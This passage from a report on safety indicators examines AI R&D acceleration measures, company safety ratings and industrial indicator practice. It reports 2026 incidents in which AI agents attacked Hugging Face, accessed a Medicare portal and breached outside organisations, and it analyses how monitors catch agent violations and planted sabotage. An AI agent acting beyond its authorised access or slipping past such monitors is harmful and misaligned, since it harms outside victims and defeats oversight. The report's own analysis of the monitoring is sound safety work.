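But such a lenient rater would also have reported at least 10 percent in February, when the index was below 1 percent. So leniency can't explain much of the rise if the same rater applied the same standard to both months and February's tasks were no easier to classify. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. People could check the ratings by independently classifying a random sample of a few hundred tasks.

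The AL4 cut-off may exaggerate how abruptly the work changed. Most of the work that wasn't at AL4 in August was at AL3, just below it. If many tasks were near the border in February, a modest change in how staff used Claude could have moved a quarter of the work into AL4. Publishing the average level alongside the share at AL4 would show whether this happened.

Even if every rating were accurate, the index would not measure safety directly. It would rise just as much if staff became careless as it would if Claude became more trustworthy and staff sensibly gave it more to do.

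### Staff surveys and outside assessments

AI companies also ask their own staff how much the models can do. When Anthropic assessed an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to conclude that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random from a large staff and all of them had agreed, as many as 17 percent of their colleagues could have disagreed.

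A March 2026 poll of 130 research staff had a more useful sample size. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, although Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

The effect of a fourfold gain in output on the pace of AI development is harder to estimate. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through this channel would require an uplift about ten times larger than it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research disputes this and guesses that progress would double if researchers' work went about five times as fast. A fourfold uplift would therefore be far from the danger point by Anthropic's estimate but close to it by Redwood's, and a bigger survey would not settle the disagreement.

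METR tried to measure the pace more directly by examining private data at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, who had used the resulting estimate to criticise Anthropic's decision about its research threshold, summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3), and that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration. thezvi adds that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. An indicator based on released models may therefore miss a change that is already visible inside the company.

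In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic and METR had much of the same evidence but different views on whether the models had crossed the threshold, which suggests that it was not precise enough to serve as an early warning.

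Readers can't settle the disagreement themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This arrangement is better than a company's unsupported word, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence.

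An average can also hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update for November reports that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. By type of task, success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. For safety, it matters which tasks the agents can do, and a company that lets them monitor training should worry more about failures in that task than about the average.

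OpenAI also reported that researchers' documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, and that the increase was faster after the July incident described below. This activity measure partly reflects how alarmed the company was, so it is as hard to interpret as a count of safety briefings that rises after injuries.

### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

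Two companies have discussed measuring the pace of development by pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token. The loss measures how badly it does this on text held back from training:

loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported that the loss of the company's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. He proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

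Loss has been measured in much the same way for years, and it doesn't reach the top of its scale as quickly as exam scores do. However, OpenAI acknowledges that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at a given loss. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the proposal and published his company's curve, but he warned in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss has drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a company could stop at the agreed loss and go on making its model more dangerous. Two companies' losses are also comparable only if they test on the same text.

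### What outside ratings measure

Readers who don't want to interpret all these figures can turn to organisations that grade the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, collected public material and survey answers until 3 June. Seven experts then graded each company in each area. The indicators have no fixed weights, so each expert decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute then averaged the grades.

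| Company | Summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Winter 2025 | Returned the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

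The five companies that returned the survey took the top five places. If rank and response were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer. But answering also gives reviewers more evidence they can credit, and taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company's rank probably depends on its openness as well as its safety.

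Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because it scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If the overall score is a simple average of the 42 grades from seven reviewers in six areas, raising three grades by one step would have kept OpenAI at C+. The institute has also added indicators on major incidents and military use since the winter, which may account for part of any change.

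*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is narrower and more detailed. It assesses twelve safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The researchers, all from SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers for each criterion would score 54 percent.

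The researchers looked for two kinds of indicator in the frameworks. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a score on a test of hacking ability. A key control indicator is a similar proxy for how well the safeguards work. A rule should link the two, so that if the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a level of its own before the company continues. To choose those levels, a company first has to state how much risk it will accept, and every company scored below 25 percent on that. Without a stated tolerance, an outsider can check whether a company kept to its threshold but not whether the threshold was set at the right level.

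Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and they warn that written commitments may not reflect practice. They also warn that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that the scoring involved judgement. The Future of Life Institute, which calls stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice, tries to go further by grading risk assessment on tests that companies have carried out, not tests they have promised. But its reviewers mostly learn about practice from what companies publish or tell them, so a well-documented weak control can look better than a strong one that the company keeps secret.

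Anthropic came first in both ratings. Their agreement adds little assurance, since both relied largely on Anthropic's documents. Neither measured how likely a company is to cause a disaster, because a company with modest safeguards and a weak model could be less dangerous than the top-ranked one.

Scoring written commitments can also encourage vague ones. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, so a company can reduce its legal risk by changing "will" to "may consider". Stelling and colleagues would detect this change if they scored the new version with their method, and they found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation.

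### Three incidents in 2026

The incidents of mid-2026 can be used to test whether any of these published numbers gave warning. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. In August, OpenAI learned that a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, had been accessed on 18 June. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported.

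| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July; OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July | 9 days from the start |
| Access to a Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI learned of it in August | 44 to 74 days |
| Breaches of three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July | At least 91 days from the earliest breach to disclosure |

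OpenAI's delays end when the company detects what happened, but Anthropic's ends when the company discloses the breaches, which it may have found much earlier. Companies that report such delays should give separate dates for the event and its discovery, containment and publication.

In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI concluded, according to its technical report, that its agents had probably carried it out. If, on 16 July, OpenAI had published a count of the incidents it had detected, that count would not have included the attack. A count published at any time in the rest of June or in July would also have left out the Medicare case.

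The published ratings did not single out the companies involved. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places in the index, for which evidence collection ended on 3 June. Some of the Anthropic breaches had happened by then, but the company did not disclose them until 30 July, so they were not in the public evidence. The nearest thing to a warning was a recommendation that OpenAI assess the risks of using models internally before using them widely. This was sensible advice, but it included no numerical measure that would have crossed a limit in June or July.

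Published capability tests showed that an agent acting outside its limits might do serious damage, but not whether those limits would hold. For example, the Future of Life Institute's report describes how Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws and wrote working attacks on its own.

Anthropic first published its figures for agent monitoring in September, after all three cases. Both companies may have tracked similar figures privately before then, and those figures may have contained warnings that outsiders never saw.

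These cases don't prove that the index ranks companies badly. The top-ranked companies may run more agents, look harder for violations and disclose more of what they find. A company with no known incidents may simply not have found any.

### Why a raw count misleads

A count of incidents depends on how much agents do, how many violations the company detects, and how many it discloses. All three can change quickly. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents, measured at list prices, rose 62 percent from September to October. If total use grew at the same rate and agents were as likely to misbehave as before, incidents would also rise 62 percent.

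The company also has to decide what counts as one incident. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Counting each agent separately would make that attack outweigh years of smaller incidents, but counting it only as a single event would make it look no worse than one agent opening a forbidden file. It makes more sense to count one event and record its severity separately, as with the explosion at Texas City.

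A company's average time to detection can get worse because it starts looking harder for violations. Suppose a company finds nine violations, each one day after it happened, then searches its old logs and finds another from 120 days ago. Its average rises from 1 day to 12.9 days, although it now knows about more of its violations. The company should report the share of violations it found within an hour, a day and a month, grouped by when they happened, and revise past quarters whenever it finds an old case.

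Dividing counts by agent activity helps, and Anthropic's figures are detailed enough to try this. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, or about 22 million agent-hours that month. A monitor checked all their actions before execution and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That is at least 21,000 blocks, or roughly 950 per million agent-hours if all the decisions came from those agents.

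The monitor may block something harmless, so a block is not necessarily a violation. When it correctly stops a dangerous action, one barrier has failed and another has worked, as when a relief valve opens at a refinery. Anthropic's second system, which reviews actions afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of the most urgent to people. If the company always sends the top 50, people will examine the same number of cases even if the number of serious ones doubles. It would be more informative to report the share of those 50 that turned out to be real violations, along with the results from a random sample of the rest.

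Each denominator has its own weakness. A faster model does more in an hour, so violations per agent-hour can rise while violations per task stay the same. Violations per decision can fall because agents read more harmless files, even if the number of violations stays the same. The most informative denominator is often the number of runs in which an agent could have done harm, for instance because it had internet access or someone's password. Chan and colleagues' list of permissions would help a company identify those runs.

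### An invented scorecard for agents

The following scorecard is for an invented company that wants to know how often its agents act outside their authorised scope. Each quarter, staff plant 200 violations in realistic test runs and count how many the monitor catches. They also investigate the monitor's alerts from real work and record the violations they confirm.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
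|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 40 million |
| Share of runs monitored | 80% | 95% |
| Planted violations detected | 140 of 200 (70%) | 188 of 200 (94%) |
| Confirmed violations | 28 | 134 |
| Confirmed violations per million agent-hours | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Estimated total violations | 50 | 150 |
| Estimated violations per million agent-hours | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Estimated violations that nobody caught | 22 | 16 |

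The estimated total corrects for the violations that monitoring misses:

confirmed violations ÷ (share of runs monitored × share of planted violations detected)

For the second quarter, this is 134 ÷ (0.95 × 0.94), or about 150. The calculation assumes that unmonitored runs are as long and as risky as monitored ones, that the monitor catches real violations as often as planted ones, and that staff confirm every real violation it catches.

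The estimated number of violations tripled, from 50 to 150, although the raw count alone would suggest that safety had become almost five times worse. The agents did four times as much work over the same period, so each hour of work seems to have become safer. People outside the company still have reason for concern, because they are exposed to three times as many violations.

The improvement per hour is also uncertain. A result of 188 out of 200 has a 95 percent interval of about 90 to 97 percent, which by itself would put the second quarter's total between 146 and 157. The small number of confirmed violations in the first quarter adds much more uncertainty. Allowing for chance in both counts and both detection tests, the second quarter's rate could be anywhere from half the first quarter's rate to about 14 percent above it.

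### What planted violations cannot show

Planted violations show how well the monitor catches the kinds of misbehaviour that testers thought of. If real violations are subtler and the monitor catches only half of them, the second quarter's total is 134 ÷ (0.95 × 0.5), or about 282. That is 7 per million agent-hours. If the first quarter's estimate was right, the violation rate rose rather than fell.

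They also can't show how often agents misbehave without being told to. Chan and colleagues note this limit of their own metric for planted sabotage, in which testers instruct a model to subvert the research, and add that the artificial setting may change the model's behaviour. The 94 percent measures the monitor's performance, so the company needs other evidence about how its agents behave.

Similar planted cases are not independent, just as hazards that an observer assesses on the same visit are not. If staff wrote ten scenarios and made twenty slight variations of each, the correct confidence interval will be much wider than 90 to 97 percent. The testers should also withhold some scenarios from the monitor's developers, who could otherwise tune it to the test.

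The tests do not cover the 5 percent of runs that nobody monitors. If violations are as common there as in monitored runs, those 2 million agent-hours would include about 7 or 8. But staff may have left these runs unmonitored because the work is unusual or secret, and if violations are ten times as common in them, there would be about 75. The company should check a random sample of these runs by hand.

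A monitor can also work as designed but apply the wrong limits. Anthropic's breaches happened in misconfigured tests, where the model's actual access differed from what the company intended. If a monitor compares actions with the permissions in the system, and those permissions are wrong, it may report no violation. Planted cases that use the same faulty permissions would not expose the problem, so someone has to check the permissions against what staff meant to allow.

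The best check on the monitor's 94 percent detection rate is to examine violations that victims, outside researchers or other departments report. For each one, staff can look up whether the monitor had flagged it and whether anyone had acted on the alert. If the monitor had caught only 3 of 10 such cases, the company should stop using 94 percent to estimate its total number of violations, even though outsiders tend to find the cases that the monitor missed. It should then turn the 7 missed cases into planted tests for the next quarter.

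## Reviewing, replacing and retiring indicators

Every safety indicator depends on beliefs about how an accident could happen and how people will record the signs of it. These beliefs can be wrong from the start or become wrong later, so a company needs to review regularly whether to keep, amend or retire each indicator. If nobody wrote down why the company chose an indicator, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

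### A review in five steps

The table below sets out a review for the invented fleet of 40 tanks, where testers sometimes left a high-level switch disabled because they didn't lock its test lever. The company now checks all 40 levers every month and relocks any loose one at once.

| Step | In the tank example | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Record the assumption behind the indicator | A switch that passed its annual test will stop a delivery if its lever is locked | Engineers and operators, with the switch's manufacturer |
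| Set a threshold and a named response | If three or more levers are loose in one month, the operations director suspends the testing contractor and has every switch retested | Senior managers |
| Audit a sample of the raw data | Someone repeats 60 randomly chosen lever checks within a day of the originals | Auditors from outside the site |
| Compare with incidents and independent measures | Overfills, deliveries that stopped late, and the manufacturer's repair records | Incident investigators |
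| Keep, amend or retire | The decision, with its reason and date | A group led by someone whose performance the number doesn't measure |

Someone needs to be responsible for acting on an indicator's warning, because the warning has no effect by itself. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes an audit of Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, two years before the 1984 gas release. The auditors reported that alarms, the gas scrubber and other safety devices were inadequate or didn't work, but the company never made sure that anyone fixed them. Leveson recommends planning the response in advance, because people tend to explain away bad news that conflicts with their other goals.

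If all 60 repeated checks agree with the originals, the rule of three puts the share of wrong records below about 5 percent. The audit can't show whether a locked lever means the switch works, so the investigators also have to compare the indicator with what happened during deliveries.

The people judged by an indicator shouldn't review it alone, because they may benefit from a lenient threshold. They may also share a mistaken belief, as the maintenance contractor's staff did about the padlock at Buncefield. But they should take part, because they know how the records are made. At Buncefield, the supervisors knew that the gauge kept sticking, but the operations manager did not know how often.

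The group should keep an indicator if its assumption still holds and its records are sound. It should amend an indicator if the link to the accident is good but the threshold, definition or data collection is poor. It should retire an indicator when the hazard has gone, when the assumption has failed and cannot be corrected, or when a better measure covers the same barrier. Someone should first check whether retiring it would leave the barrier without an indicator.

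A long run of perfect results isn't enough reason to retire an indicator, because the checks may be helping to keep the barrier sound. A company that wants to spend less on the checks could do them less often and see whether the results change.

An annual review is a sensible minimum. The company should also review an indicator after a serious incident that the indicator gave no warning of, or when the equipment, the contractor or any reward tied to the indicator changes.

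### Leveson's assumption-based indicators

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derives indicators from the assumptions behind a safety analysis. Any such analysis assumes that equipment will work as expected, people will follow certain procedures and conditions will stay within certain limits. In her method, a leading indicator is a sign that one of these assumptions has failed or is weakening.

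The collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 illustrates the idea. Both the air traffic controllers and TCAS, an onboard collision-avoidance system, could tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The safety of the arrangement depended on assumptions such as these:

- Two controllers would be on duty.
- If the controller and TCAS gave conflicting instructions, the pilots would follow TCAS.
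- Airlines would train their pilots to do so.

Leveson reports that the control centre had been breaking the first assumption at night for some time. The airline's training had not met the third for a long time either, and apparently nobody was assigned to check it, or whoever was assigned wasn't doing so. Both failures would have been easy to find in staff rosters and training records before aircraft came too close.

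Leveson finds the assumptions using a hazard analysis method called STPA. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and map who or what controls the process, including managers and regulators. They then ask how each control action could be unsafe, for example if someone omits it or takes it too late. The analysis covers accidents in which the components all work as designed but interact badly.

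When an assumption is vulnerable, the company can take a "shaping action" to help keep it true, such as installing an interlock that forces two steps to happen in the right order. It can also take a "hedging action" to prepare for the assumption's failure, or identify a "signpost", a foreseeable change, such as new construction nearby, that will trigger a fresh analysis. For each indicator, the company records the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if it has failed.

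For example, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA set up an independent technical authority to approve engineering decisions. One assumption was that engineers would use it. If approvals became slow, engineers might start working around it, so Leveson suggests tracking how long approvals take. A significant increase would lead to a review of the cause before engineers began avoiding the process.

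Leveson selects assumptions by asking whether they could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, not how likely they are to fail. She distrusts early probability estimates, and cites the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787 as an example. The assumed rate of dangerous failures was one in 10 million flight hours, but two happened in the first 52,000 hours. At the assumed rate, the expected number of failures in that time was 0.0052, and the chance of two or more was about one in 74,000. Even one failure would have been a good reason to question the estimate.

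The drawback is that many assumptions could plausibly fail. Leveson would rank them by the severity of the harm, but a manager can't decide from severity alone whether to check an assumption daily or once a year. She argues that shaping and hedging actions can deal with most assumptions, leaving fewer to monitor continually. Her team's analysis of NASA's new authority listed 250 risks. Before the Columbia accident, the shuttle program had been collecting 600 metrics a month, none of which helped to predict it.

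There is some evidence that the method is practical. Dokas and colleagues applied a version of it to a drinking-water plant and found 43 warning signs, but the plant was already using only 6 of them. Staff and managers considered 14 important enough to add to their safety system. This shows that the method can produce indicators that people at a plant want, but not that those indicators prevent accidents. Leveson calls her experience of documenting the assumptions behind TCAS anecdotal.

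### UL 4600: an indicator tied to a claim

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It is built around a safety case, a structured argument that a product is safe for a stated use (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

In ANSI/UL 4600, "safety performance indicator" has a narrower meaning than usual. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines it as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. A camera's miss rate, say 1 percent of objects, is only a metric until the safety case states how many misses the vehicle can tolerate, given its other sensors. If the camera misses more than that, the claim is in doubt and the company has to re-examine its argument.

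*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) works through a similar example from aviation. A neural network estimates an aircraft's position from optical sensors, and a controller uses the estimate to steer along the runway centreline. If the markings are obscured, a barrier called perception failover should disengage the network before the aircraft strays too far. The paper's example stops at reassessing the risk, so the response in the last row is a suggestion added here.

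| Part | Taxiing on a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility |
|---|---|
| Claim | Perception failover works at least as reliably as it did in testing |
| Metric | Number of times it fails to disengage the network as specified |
| Threshold | No more than 2 failures in 10 taxi operations |
| Response to a breach | The safety manager stops autonomous taxiing in these conditions until engineers have explained the failures |

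The barrier worked in 24 of 32 tests, a reliability of 75 percent. Suppose the operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the network disengages, so that planes clear the runway sooner. Denney and Pai say the metric must still count failures against the original requirement. Otherwise the operator would relax the indicator along with the barrier, and the metric would not show the change.

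With 4 failures in the next 10 operations, the indicator is breached. The updated estimate of reliability combines the tests with the new data:

(24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) = 0.714

Denney and Pai also revise the share of operations in which the markings are obscured, from 5 to 6.7 percent. Together, the two changes raise the estimated chance of leaving the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, an increase of 49 percent. The risk still falls in the "low" category of the operator's risk matrix, so someone who looked only at the category would miss the increase. If the operator then relaxes the emergency braking too, the risk rises to about 15 times its original level, perhaps without any accident to reveal the change.

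The threshold in this example is too sensitive. A barrier that still works 75 percent of the time has about a 47 percent chance of failing 3 or more times in 10 attempts, so a breach can't refute the claim by itself. Koopman and Kane define a breach as falsifying the claim, but they recognise this problem for rare incidents, where a company has to look at the whole fleet's history to tell whether one event is part of a trend.

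The calculation also seems to count operations as successes when the barrier was never needed. Denney and Pai infer that the markings were obscured on 4 of the 10 occasions, and the barrier failed on all 4. If the calculation included only those 4 of the 10, when the barrier was needed, the estimate would be 24 ÷ 36, or 67 percent.

A better threshold would be 15 failures in 40 demands. If the barrier's reliability hadn't changed, the count would reach 15 only about 5 percent of the time, but if the failure rate had doubled to 50 percent, it would do so about 96 percent of the time. However, 40 demands would take longer to accumulate, about 800 operations if the markings are obscured in 5 percent of them. The operator could use both thresholds, examining the recordings after 3 failures in 10 demands and stopping autonomous taxiing after 15 in 40.

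### Hazards that nobody assumed

An indicator can stay within its threshold while the claim it supports is false. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a safety case is too large for every claim to have an indicator, and that a warning may come too late for engineers to prevent an accident.

Ratiu and colleagues propose a second set of indicators, "meta-SPIs", to monitor the original ones. One records each accident or loss that happens without an earlier breach in the lower parts of the safety case. Another records new breaches that occur before staff have finished analysing the previous ones, a sign that the company can't keep up. A third records breaches that recur after the company has supposedly fixed the problem. These are useful prompts for a review, but Ratiu and colleagues have not yet tested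 them, and the first works only after an accident or loss has happened.

Leveson's method has the same limit, since analysts can't monitor an assumption they don't know they are making. After an accident that the indicators gave no sign of, she wants the company to find out why. If it had identified the assumption but never checked it, the monitoring failed. If nobody had identified it, the company should look for the flaw in its analysis, because the same flaw may have hidden other assumptions. A company can ask the same questions before an accident happens, by investigating harmless surprises such as equipment behaving in a way that no scenario included.

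### Why organisations revised their measures

The industry standard API RP 754 was written in response to the Texas City explosion, but its second edition was based mostly on experience of using the first. The CSB had asked the American Petroleum Institute and the steelworkers' union to develop the standard together, but the union left the committee in August 2009, objecting that management had too many of the votes. The institute published the first edition the following April. The CSB later criticised the committee for having no community representatives, regulators, or specialists in fields such as statistics.

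The committee reopened the standard in August 2013, after two full years of data collection, and published the second edition in April 2016. Kelly Keim, its vice-chair, explains the changes in Chemical Processing's *Process Safety* (2017). The committee raised the damage threshold for fires and explosions in Tier 1, the most serious class, from $25,000 to $100,000, to bring them closer in significance to other Tier 1 events. Fires and explosions with damage between the two figures moved to Tier 2. The committee also lowered the Tier 1 threshold for indoor releases from 50 to 10 percent of the outdoor quantity, because modelling showed that smaller releases could be just as harmful indoors.

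The committee kept hours worked as the denominator because the alternatives gave much the same results. It also added a severity index but voted against making it compulsory. None of the changes Keim describes addresses the CSB's objection that a single site has too few events to show a trend. Raising the damage threshold meant that even fewer fires counted as Tier 1. The fourth edition, from August 2026, adjusts the cost thresholds again, this time for inflation.

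After a series of deaths in Queensland, Australia, the engineer Sean Brady reviewed 47 deaths in the state's mines and quarries between 2000 and 2019. He considered the lost-time injury rate easy to manipulate, and proposed that the regulator instead use the rate of serious accidents, meaning those that kill someone or put them in hospital. A manager can bring an injured miner back on light duties to avoid a lost day, but would find it harder to keep someone out of hospital. But serious accidents are less common, so it would take longer to detect a change at a single mine.

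Two recent revisions in AI were to measures of capability, not safety. Companies and outsiders use capability measures to judge how dangerous a model could be, so errors in them can affect decisions about safeguards.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set of tasks behind the organisation's time horizon estimates from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of these and estimated the times for the rest.

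The larger set quickly became too easy. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes it as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do almost all the tasks. In March, METR lowered recent estimates by up to 20 percent to correct an unrelated mistake. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the mistake was in regularization, a technique that keeps a statistical model from fitting its data too closely, and fixing it had less effect on the estimates for earlier models.

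OpenAI chose to abandon rather than repair SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used to compare their models. In February 2026, it said that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. The Decoder describes the audit behind this decision in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

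At least 82 of the 500 problems were therefore faulty. The share among the other 362 could be much lower, because OpenAI chose the 138 for their high failure rate. Repairing the flawed tests would have stopped them from understating models' abilities, but remembered answers would still have inflated the scores, so retiring the benchmark was reasonable.

### Keeping results comparable after a change

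The change to API RP 754 shows how a revision can create a false improvement. Suppose a company had 20 Tier 1 events in the final year of the old rules, including 6 fires that each did between $25,000 and $100,000 of damage, and 15 events the next year under the new rules. Its published count fell by 25 percent. But if it reclassifies the 6 fires under the new rules, and nothing else changes category, the count rose slightly, from 14 to 15.

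The company can make this correction only if it recorded the cost of each fire. It should therefore keep the details of every event, not just the tier, so that it can restate past years' figures when a definition changes. Where details are missing, it can count events under both definitions for a year or more and use the ratio between the counts to adjust older figures. This adjustment is less reliable because the mix of events may have differed in earlier years.

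METR handled its January revision well. It retested 14 of the 33 models on the new tasks and published the old and new estimates side by side. Because it was also replacing the software that runs the tests, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems to separate the effects of the two changes. It attributed a relatively small share of the difference in its estimates to the new software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still includes both series, with links to the analysis code and raw data.

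The comparison shows how much the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones, although neither model had changed. Combining GPT-4's figure from the old series with GPT-5's from the new one would give a ratio of 25, which is not the ratio on either set of tasks.

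Joining two series can also hide the effect of a revision. METR couldn't retest some of the oldest models, so it combined their old estimates with new ones for later models. The revision left the doubling time of horizons at about 196 days over the whole period since 2019, which hid a drop from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023.

### When to leave a measure alone

Frequent revisions make trends hard to follow and give managers more chances to replace a bad result with a better one. But leaving a known mistake uncorrected for continuity misleads everyone who relies on the number. A company should correct errors as soon as it finds them and restate the affected figures, as METR did in March. Improvements that aren't urgent, such as a finer set of categories, can wait for a scheduled revision.

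Reviewers should settle a new definition before anyone calculates its effect on current results. If the new figure looks better than the old one, the company should publish both for at least a year. Looking at several revisions together also helps. METR's changes raised some estimates and lowered others, and the second edition of API RP 754 loosened one threshold and tightened another. If every revision over ten years has made the company look safer, its board should ask an outsider to recalculate the figures under the original rules.

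A change in operations should sometimes be treated as a warning, even if it seems to justify a new threshold. The plant at Bhopal stored a toxic chemical that had to stay cool. According to Leveson, when staff turned off the refrigeration unit, most likely to save money, they also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. The alarm could then no longer give an early warning. Anyone who proposes to relax a threshold should first have to show that the plant can safely tolerate the new level.
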